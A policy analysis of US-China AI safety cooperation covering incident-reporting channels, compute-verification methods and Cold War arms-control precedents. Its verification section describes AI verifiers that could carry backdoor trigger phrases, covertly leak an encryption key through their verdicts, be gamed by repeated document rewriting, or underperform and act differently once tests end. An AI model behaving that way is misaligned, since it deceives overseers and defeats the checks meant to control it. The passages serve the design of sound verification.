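Chinese and American experts mostly recommend starting small. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao points out that the two governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another, despite a growing number of incidents involving advanced AI. Writing from the American side, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Before the first AI crisis*, arguing that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before something goes wrong. Both pieces appeared before the governments published their texts, but their advice would still apply to a channel that exists only on paper.

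The talks of May 2024 show how regular contact can fail when the right people do not attend. The United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. If an engineer wants to discuss log formats and a diplomat wants to discuss principles, each may consider the meeting a waste of time. An incident channel needs both people who understand the evidence and people with the authority to act on it. Brookings also wants the governments to settle how the talks will handle open-weight models and controls on chip exports.

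Chinese commentary gives more weight to joint institutions. China Economic Net's article proposes that the two countries share experience, assess risks together and build common mechanisms, partly to reduce misjudgement. It covers how to handle sudden dangers as well as wider rules for AI. This agenda overlaps with Bessent's on safety tests and human control, so the two sides could begin there and leave the rest to other forums. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press report, quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who also sees value in the emphasis on working-level contact, which could make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

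These proposals require a list of reportable events, people with the authority to answer and information that is safe to share. None requires the two countries' models to agree about history. Chan warns that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The closest precedent for a staffed channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create. They opened the following year, in the State Department in Washington and the Defence Ministry in Moscow. The two countries already had a hotline for their leaders to use in a crisis. The centres handled more routine communication, with staff working around the clock to exchange notices that treaties required, such as warnings of missile launches, mostly in fixed formats.

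The fixed formats matter for AI because they remove much of the need for interpretation. Under a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area. Both governments could use these notices even though they disagreed about the Cold War and their official histories and newspapers contradicted each other.

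Routine messages also kept the system working. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in about 12 years, or nearly six a day. Staff who handle messages every day know the forms, notice when a line fails and recognise an unusual message. Staff on an AI channel used only for disasters would get no such practice. The United States and China could give them some by sending test messages every week, or by reporting minor cases in which an agent left its test environment and did no harm.

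A notice also has to reach the right person. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket launched in January 1995, but the information did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. A failure to pass on an accurate notice caused the scare, rather than a disagreement about facts or values. The missing staffing plan for the AI channel matters because its notices could also fail to reach the people who need them.

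AI incidents differ from missile launches in ways that limit the comparison. Governments own the missiles and know when they will launch them, but private companies run most AI tests and may not know that an agent has escaped. Satellites and radar can detect a launch, so a false notice would soon be discovered, whereas an agent's actions may be visible only in the logs of the company that ran it and of the victim. Most launch notices also concern planned events, while AI incidents are unplanned. Governments can't pass on warnings they haven't received, so they would need to require companies in their own countries to report incidents to them quickly.

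The centres' record with cyber incidents is less encouraging. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for warnings about dangerous activity in each other's networks. Three years later, American officials used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived, but the link did nothing to settle whether the accusation was true, and Russia continued to deny any interference.

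China has some experience of giving such notices. It has had an agreement with Russia on missile launches since 2009, and it gave the United States advance warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024. But in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two governments had a telephone line, but neither was obliged to answer it. Both knew that China had sent the balloon, but they disagreed about its purpose.

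Narrow agreements may last longer than broad ones. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required. But it said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement, which requires little and protects both sides from mistaking a test launch for an attack.

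## Verifying agreements between rival states

A government loses little by giving notice of a missile test, so it has little reason to cheat. But a country that secretly broke a limit on AI training could gain a military or commercial lead, so each side would want proof that the other was complying. The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI training. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that their arrangements of September 2026 include no means of verification or enforcement. She treats them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation) rather than arms control.

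Researchers have nevertheless worked out how governments might check compliance with a stricter agreement. Most of the methods rely on physical measurements or computer records, which a model's view of history can hardly affect. Premise 4 is stronger where a person or a model has to judge what the evidence means.

### What a state would have to prove

An agreement could limit the size of training runs, ban certain work in data centres or require a model to pass a test before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers must confirm that the computing a state declares produced the model the state says it did, and that the model has the required properties. They must also make sure there is no undeclared computing in either known or hidden data centres.

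Many of these rules depend on a numerical limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The parties can express it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and they must list the types of chip that count. Two governments can apply such a rule even if they disagree about why AI is dangerous. Their values matter more when they negotiate the threshold. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying that a model stayed below a limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

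Verifiers could check a limit on training runs through compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work it can show it did. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 200,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available in 90 days. If verifiers confirm that 750,000 went to permitted work, the remaining 150,000 are too few for a banned run. But two such centres would together have 300,000 left, which would be enough if they could train a model jointly. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). The parties would therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-days across each country.

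Even honest accounts of computing use may not add up. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations in theory may take 1.5 × 10^25. A suspicious verifier could mistake the difference for hidden work.

### Measurements, records and judgements

| Method | What it mainly relies on | Where national differences between models could matter |
|---|---|---|
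| Counting chips on site | Physical measurement | Almost nowhere |
| Power and current sensors | Physical measurement | Almost nowhere |
| Monitoring network traffic | Records | When someone interprets the contents |
| Re-running declared work | Records | Almost nowhere |
| Security features in chips | Records | Almost nowhere |
| Testing a model | Records and judgement | Choice of questions and grading |
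| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Judgement | Translation, summaries and estimates of honesty |

Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as ready to use, although they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor continuously. A chip could also prove its rough location by replying quickly to servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from somewhere else.

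Tracking chips does involve one contested fact, the status of Taiwan. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring chips from the factory onwards, and most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. Beijing and Taipei disagree about who has the right to let inspectors into those factories. An agreement could be worded to avoid this question, for example by having the manufacturer sign instead of a government. As with incident reports, the dispute does not depend on language models.

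Sensors can show what a chip is doing without revealing its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) provides recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, everyday use of models and non-AI work, including training hidden inside declared everyday use. An operator can try to disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fool measures of how hard its chips are working by accepting, for example, a 20 percent increase in costs. They suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code to record the pattern of permitted work and look for later departures from it. A classifier trained on the H200 recordings could make mistakes, but it would read electrical signals rather than text, so opinions about Taiwan would not affect its results.

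*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all data entering and leaving a data centre's clusters at the connection to the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of how the operator used its chips, leaving the question of compliance for later. This separation helps rivals because they can agree that a record is genuine before they argue about what it means.

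Verifiers could also repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match. Suppose an operator divides its records into 100 segments and has falsified 10 of them. A verifier who picks 20 at random has a 90 percent chance of including at least one false segment. If the operator has falsified only two, the chance falls to 36 percent. Large violations are therefore easier to catch than small ones, provided re-running a false segment exposes it.

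Security features inside chips could keep signed records of what the chips ran. Baker and colleagues think these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but only if both sides trust the suppliers. A Chinese official might fear that an American-designed chip contained a backdoor. Because that fear is about hardware, it would remain even if the two countries' language models gave the same answers to every question.

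Tests of a model depend more on judgement. Scher and Thiergart distinguish between an authentic evaluation, which tests the right model and reports the real result, and an effective one, which measures what it is meant to measure. Verifiers can check authenticity with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If the tested model and the model in use have the same hash, they are the same model. Effectiveness is harder to check, because testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the developer may have trained it to perform badly.

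*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar contrast with nuclear treaties. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Experts from either side could check the physical measurements against an objective standard. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will not cause harm, so testers have to infer whether it is safe from its answers and behaviour.

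The last group of methods relies on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and coached them. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent, although third parties may find the agencies' conclusions hard to check.

Some of the verification methods least exposed to national differences are not ready yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip- and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on site visits and interviews. Political bias doesn't affect a count of chips, but it could affect the language model that inspectors would probably use to translate the interviews and summarise the files.

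### When an AI system helps to verify

Verifiers may need to see a developer's most closely guarded secrets, including its code, internal messages and the model itself. A human inspector could pass these to an intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could instead read the material in a secure facility and release only a short result, such as whether it found a violation. One of their examples is an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would design together to test each other's models. Other systems would search security video from data centres or check whether a deployed model was doing banned work. In 2024 the pair estimated that systems able to do this confidential work would take one to four years to develop, and warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

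Political bias would matter more in some of these jobs than in others. Any competent model would read an invoice for 5,000 chips the same way. But a message asking staff to keep a project out of the quarterly report could show either concealment or ordinary accounting. Germani and Spitale's results suggest that a model might interpret the message differently when told which country it came from. Verifiers could remove names and nationalities, but sometimes the sender's identity is the evidence. They could also mix in invented messages with known correct interpretations and measure how often the model misreads those attributed to each country.

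The main risk in using a model to grade tests is that judge models disagree, as they already do in joint evaluations. In inspection summaries, the risk is that small changes of wording alter the meaning. An operator who "could not produce" a log may have had a computer fault, while one who "refused to produce" it has probably broken the agreement. A summary could link each sentence to its source passage so that officials can check the original before accusing anyone.

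Neither side is likely to accept a verifier that the other side built alone. The state under inspection would fear a leak, even from a model that can answer only "permitted" or "not permitted". Each answer carries one bit, so 256 answers are enough to reveal a typical encryption key if the model secretly encodes the key in them. Releasing one overall verdict a month would limit the leak, but the inspectors would learn less.

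The inspecting state would fear that the model had learned to overlook violations. A developer can train a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and the inspected state could then include that phrase in its files. Even without a backdoor, someone could write a document that causes the model to approve all the files around it. A model that nobody had tampered with could also overlook violations because of a national bias, and the inspecting state might not be able to tell this bias from sabotage.

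A model from a third country might not be neutral. The Chinese-language answers about Xinjiang from France's Mistral Medium, for example, were not neutral. The third country might also be an ally of one side.

### Open, joint and paired models

An open-weight verifier would let both governments test the same model as often as they liked and use a hash to confirm that nobody had replaced it. But publishing a model's weights does not explain its behaviour, and both governments could still miss a backdoor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

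Openness also makes cheating easier, because a government with its own copy of the verifier could rewrite incriminating documents until the model passed them, then put only those versions in its files. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend hiding a classifier's workings from the country under inspection. The inspector therefore wants to keep the verifier unpredictable, while the inspected state wants to examine it before letting it near its secrets. They could compromise by publishing the model but keeping secret which documents it would read.

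The two countries would have less to fear from the verifier if they built it together. Engineers from both could choose the training data, watch the training and later re-run parts of it. They could train the model for a narrow job, such as matching chip orders to delivery records, which would leave less room for political views to affect the result. Scher and Thiergart think such a process could convince both countries that the model had no backdoor. That may be optimistic, because one side's engineers could hide harmful examples among millions of harmless ones. The countries would also have to share expertise and agree on what counts as a violation before they could train a model to find one.

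The simplest arrangement is to give the same files to one model from each country. The value of this arrangement depends on what happens when the models disagree. In the invented example below, the files contain 100 documents that show violations and 10,000 innocent ones. Each honest model misses 10 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the innocent documents, and the two models make their mistakes independently. A rigged model flags nothing.

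| Rule for sending a document to human reviewers | Violations missed | Innocent documents reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Either model flags it, both honest | 1 | 396 |
| Both models flag it, both honest | 19 | 4 |
| Either model flags it, one rigged | 10 | 200 |
| Both models flag it, one rigged | 100 | 0 |

If a flag from either model is enough to send a document to reviewers, a government cannot hide violations by rigging its own model, because the rival's model can still flag them. It could rig its model to flag everything, but the reviewers would soon notice. If both models must flag a document, one rigged model can block every accusation. Requiring only one flag takes more of the reviewers' time and lets foreigners see more innocent documents, so the state under inspection would have reason to resist it.

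Models from rival states would not make mistakes independently, partly because their developers train on much of the same text. Suppose each of two models misses 10 of 100 violations. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same violation about once, but if half of each model's misses were shared, five violations would escape both. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the documents that both models pass. Officials should use the models to search for violations, but decide whether to make an accusation based on the document itself.

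Scher and Thiergart also consider asking every country to train its ordinary models to refuse to help break international agreements on AI. This would be cheap to try, but they estimate that making it work could take anywhere from one to 100 years. A developer could secretly train a model to make exceptions or remove the rule later, and current tests cannot reliably show how a model tends to behave. National differences could affect this proposal more than any other, because a model would have to interpret the agreement wherever its meaning was unclear, and a government might have trained the model to prefer that government's interpretation.

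### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

Physical measurement alone does not prevent disputes. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. For most of the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

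The accusations relied on earthquake sensors outside the Soviet Union. Seismologists measure the magnitude of the waves from an explosion and convert it into a yield, the energy released. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gives the general formula in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988):

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield) + correction for the test site

American experts had worked out the formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet sites is cooler and lets more of the energy through, so an explosion there produced a larger magnitude than an equal one in Nevada. OTA put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units and presented calculations that used 0.35.

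Because the scale is logarithmic, that small difference has a large effect on the estimated yield. If b is 0.75 and an analyst ignores an offset of 0.35, the logarithm of the estimated yield is too high by 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.467. The estimate is then 10^0.467, or about 2.93, times the true yield, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440. Offsets of 0.3 and 0.4 give estimates of about 377 and 512 kilotons.

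Published coefficients support this estimate. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives magnitude as 4.45 + 0.75 log10(yield in kilotons) for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and 3.92 + 0.81 log10(yield in kilotons) for Nevada. A 150-kiloton explosion therefore has a magnitude of 6.08 at Semipalatinsk and 5.68 in Nevada, a gap of 0.40. Putting the Soviet magnitude into the Nevada formula gives a yield of about 467 kilotons. This differs slightly from 440 because the two formulas have different slopes as well as different constants.

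American officials had good reason to expect the problem. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, for which the Nevada formula gave 300. In 1977 the government's scientific reviewers agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. They accepted a greater risk of false accusations so that they could be confident of not underestimating Soviet tests.

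If the true offset was 0.35, correcting for half of it would still make a 150-kiloton test look like about 257 kilotons. According to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, people who believed the Soviet Union was cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. With the full correction, the six largest tests at the main Soviet site between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons in OTA's figures. A few estimates were higher, but random error would put some above the limit even if every test was legal. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed the limit.

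The treaty required each country to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas for estimating yields. But the exchange depended on ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify partly because they doubted the estimates. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

### Measuring at each other's sites

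In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test on site, first in Nevada on 17 August and then at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), each side could use the techniques it had proposed. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield.

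Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, cites a newspaper report that the American measurement of the Soviet test was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122, a difference of about 6 percent. The governments kept the official figures secret.

The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans. According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet sensors had measured 140. American officials said the true yield was below the limit, which was plausible because CORRTEX readings could be wrong by about 30 percent. Measurement error could also explain why Soviet tests had appeared slightly too large. OTA had already concluded that seismic sensors could be about as accurate as CORRTEX once calibrated for the site.

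The experiment helped the two countries agree on detailed verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue nuclear testing and exaggerated the uncertainty in measurement to delay a complete ban. In their view, measurement was never the main obstacle. The White House rejected a proposal for seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own stations near the Soviet test site, so he was not neutral. But OTA, which worked for Congress,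 also found that the seismic evidence did not support the accusations.

### What the precedent shows about models

The makers of the American formula fitted it to conditions in one place, and others then applied it elsewhere. National models can have the same fault. The resulting error was always in the same direction, so more measurements did not remove it. OTA calculated that combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, would reduce the random uncertainty to a factor of 1.5 but leave any error in the site correction. Similarly, asking ten judge models that share a bias would not remove that bias.

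The remedy could also work for some AI verifiers. Each side could supply test records with known answers, such as logs of agents that did or did not break into a computer, and run them through both countries' models. If one model flagged 12 percent of the harmless Chinese logs as violations but only 4 percent of the harmless American ones, the partners would know the size and direction of its error. They could then correct the error or stop using the model for that job.

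This works only if the partners have an answer they both accept. A nuclear explosion has a true yield, even if nobody can measure it exactly, but no instrument can measure whether a model should help to organise a protest. The precedent therefore supports separability for technical facts but offers little help with norms. The two governments' argument over a physical quantity also shows that technical facts can remain in dispute for more than a decade, even when no language models are involved.

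Models are also harder to calibrate than the rock at a nuclear test site. Sykes divided one Soviet testing area into three parts because the same explosion would produce slightly different magnitudes in each, and a model's errors could vary far more between topics, languages and prompts. A developer can train a model to behave well during tests and differently afterwards, a problem scientists did not face when measuring the ground beneath Semipalatinsk. Developers also update their models every few months, so rival governments would need to name the exact version they had calibrated, check its hash before each use and repeat the calibration whenever either side wanted to replace it.

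## Whether disagreement about facts or strategic rivalry is the larger obstacle

In talks between the United States and China on AI, competition and distrust have been larger obstacles than disagreement about facts, and there is little sign that differences between the two countries' models have mattered. This partly supports the idea that technical facts can be separated from politics. But governments have also fought for decades over technical facts, usually when one of them controlled the evidence and feared being blamed.

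### Arms control between governments that disagreed

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing their countries' numbers of long-range missile launchers. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of the ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The American and Soviet governments gave opposite accounts of who was the aggressor in the Vietnam War, and neither had to change its account to sign.

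The agreements needed only a few shared facts, mainly how many missile silos and submarines each side had. Both sides could count these by satellite, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The Soviet delegation did not volunteer figures for its forces, so the negotiators worked largely from American figures.

Rivalry stopped the next agreement, SALT II. The two countries signed it in June 1979, but in January 1980, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. Some senators already doubted that the United States could verify the treaty. The invasion made Americans less willing to sign any deal with Moscow, although it provided no new information about missiles.

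A dispute about facts held up talks on reducing troops in central Europe, which began in Vienna in 1973. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, declared about 150,000 fewer soldiers there than NATO estimated. Both alliances wanted to end up with equal numbers, so this gap kept them from agreeing on how many soldiers each should withdraw. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty. In 1990 the same governments agreed to limit tanks, artillery and aircraft, which inspectors can count more easily than people. Relations had also improved greatly by then, so easier counting was not the only reason for the agreement.

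### Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, which would have meant that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

Doctors could have settled the question quickly, because anthrax from meat mainly attacks the gut, while inhaled anthrax attacks the chest. But the Soviet government controlled the city, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died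 in villages farther along the same line.

Settling the facts about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak did not produce an inspection system for biological weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections for all members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Yet the members had managed a smaller step without agreeing on the facts. In 1986, when Moscow still blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, they agreed to report unusual outbreaks to each other.

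Shared facts help cooperation only if both sides can tolerate what they reveal. In 1980, the truth would not have made the American and Soviet governments trust each other more, because the Soviet Union was running a huge secret weapons programme and proof of it would have confirmed the worst American suspicions.

The "yellow rain" accusation was probably false, and it lasted even longer. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory reported toxins in a few samples. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and matched the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate together in flight. Other government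 laboratories could not confirm the toxins. United Nations investigators could not enter the areas of the alleged attacks and reached no firm conclusion. The United States has never withdrawn the charge.

Both accusations still stood in December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let each side inspect the other's missile bases. American officials believed that Moscow had cheated on an earlier treaty, but they signed this one because inspections would let them check whether it was complying.

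### The origin of COVID-19

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best historical support for the fear that a disputed fact can damage safety cooperation. A team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, which let scientists abroad start work on tests and vaccines. Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

Investigators later had much more trouble getting data. A joint team from China and the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", but China had not given the foreign members the raw records on 174 early patients. The United States and 13 other governments complained about the delays and the missing data. That July, Chinese officials rejected a plan for further work that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. In June 2025 the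 WHO's advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. It could not rule out a leak, because China still had not shared genetic sequences from early patients or details of the laboratories' work.

The US and Chinese governments both made it harder to find out how COVID-19 began. American officials promoted the lab-leak theory before showing much evidence for it, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley.

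The refusal to share data was at least as much a cause of the dispute as a result of it. Despite the dispute, the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, with China in favour and no votes against. The agreement included plans for sharing samples and data on dangerous germs. The United States took no part because it had already begun to leave the WHO, partly over the organisation's handling of COVID-19.

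### When a factual dispute blocks cooperation

| Disputed fact | Who controlled the best evidence | Whether an agreement depended on the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the aggressor in Vietnam | Nobody in particular | No | Missile agreements in 1972 |
| Number of Warsaw Pact troops | The Warsaw Pact | Yes | No troop treaty by 1989 |
| Cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | The Soviet Union | Yes for biological weapons, no for missiles | No biological inspections, but a missile treaty in 1987 |
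| Origin of COVID-19 | Mainly China | Partly | Missing data, and a pandemic agreement without the United States |

Factual disputes did the most damage when an agreement depended on the answer and one side could withhold the evidence. When either condition was missing, governments usually worked around the dispute. The Threshold Test Ban dispute also fits this pattern, since it eased when each side let the other measure an explosion on its territory.

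Outsiders can check some facts about AI but not others. Anyone with enough computers can test an open-weight model's hacking skills, much as both superpowers could count missile silos from space. An accident inside a company's closed laboratory is more like the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, because the company and its government hold the logs and would take the blame. Separability is therefore a reasonable assumption for tests of published models, but a poor one for accidents that a government wants to hide. What a country's chatbots tell people about history doesn't matter much in either case.

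The rival explanation is that governments fail to cooperate because they fear losing a race. A rough calculation shows how a government with this fear could accept the facts about a risk and still refuse a joint limit on AI training. Suppose it thinks the limit would remove a 20 percent chance of a disaster with a harm of 100 units, so the limit is worth 20 if both sides keep to it. It also sees a 40 percent chance that the other side will cheat, in which case the limit prevents nothing and the government loses 40 by falling behind. The expected value is 0.6 × 20 - 0.4 × 40, or -4, so the government refuses.

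If it thought the chance of cheating was only 30 percent, the expected value would rise to 2 and it would accept. Raising its estimate of the probability of the disaster from 20 to 30 percent would have the same effect. An exchange of testing methods might bring a benefit of only 5, but if the loss from being cheated were also only 5, the exchange would have an expected value of 1 and be worthwhile even at the original level of distrust.

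The Tiananmen death toll is not part of this calculation. A slanted model could still affect the result by making officials think the other side is more likely to cheat, or by leading the two governments to different estimates of the danger. Research on whether divergence affects diplomacy should test for these two effects.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement and started no joint project. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American controls on chip exports. China's delegation came mainly from the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks as part of its wider relationship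 with the United States. The White House and the State Department treated them more as a specialised discussion of security.

Brookings blames this mismatch for letting politics and trade take over the meeting, and describes the American team as technical experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes the whole channel as the work of generalists. Its explanation is an "expertise-authority gap": in both countries, the people who can test advanced models mostly lack the power to make decisions, while those with that power can't test models. CAISI, for example, evaluates models but cannot stop a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though some members do. This gap is a separate obstacle from rivalry and factual disagreement, and it could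 waste a meeting even between governments that trusted each other.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings points out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy was in its own interest, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. The statement required neither side to give up much and included no way to check compliance. It shows that rivalry does not prevent all cooperation, but not that the two sides could agree to a larger sacrifice.

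Donald Trump named rivalry as an obstacle after meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that these were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", as quoted by Geopolitechs. China soon announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Neither government would have to give up its competitive position to pursue that aim.

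Experts disagreed about how much the United States and China should attempt. According to Brookings, the former US official Chris McGuire wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's own. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who wrote the Brookings piece, recommended exchanging technical practices without bargaining and excluding chip controls from the talks. They suggested discussing cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would cover a model's false answers only if they could cause that kind of damage, which would exclude false answers about history and territory.

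### What counts as a frontier model

Before the September summit, the analyst Paul Triolo expected officials to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier AI model". The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quotes him as saying the first meeting was "unlikely to solve any major problems".

"Frontier" usually means the most advanced models, but the term doesn't specify whether to measure computing power, skill or danger. Views also differ on who is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). American officials have typically put Chinese models a few months behind, while some industry leaders see the two countries as level. If a rule covered only models close to the world's best, a small change in the definition could decide whether it covered DeepSeek.

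Secrecy also makes agreement harder. An American executive order of June 2026 created a process for designating "covered frontier models", but the test for which models qualify is classified, according to the Asia Society. American negotiators might therefore be unable to show Chinese negotiators the definition they were defending. China has published a framework that grades AI risks and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so the two sides share at least some topics.

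This is the step where disagreement about facts and norms mattered most. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong model for AI at this stage. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought so because the countries see the risks differently and there is a lack of data. Both problems concern facts about AI itself, and more testing could reduce them. The article doesn't report anyone at the event attributing them to the output of each country's models.

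### Chips and distillation

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, but his government tightened the controls again just before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. The two sides mostly agree on what the controls do but disagree about whether they are fair. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China accuses the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

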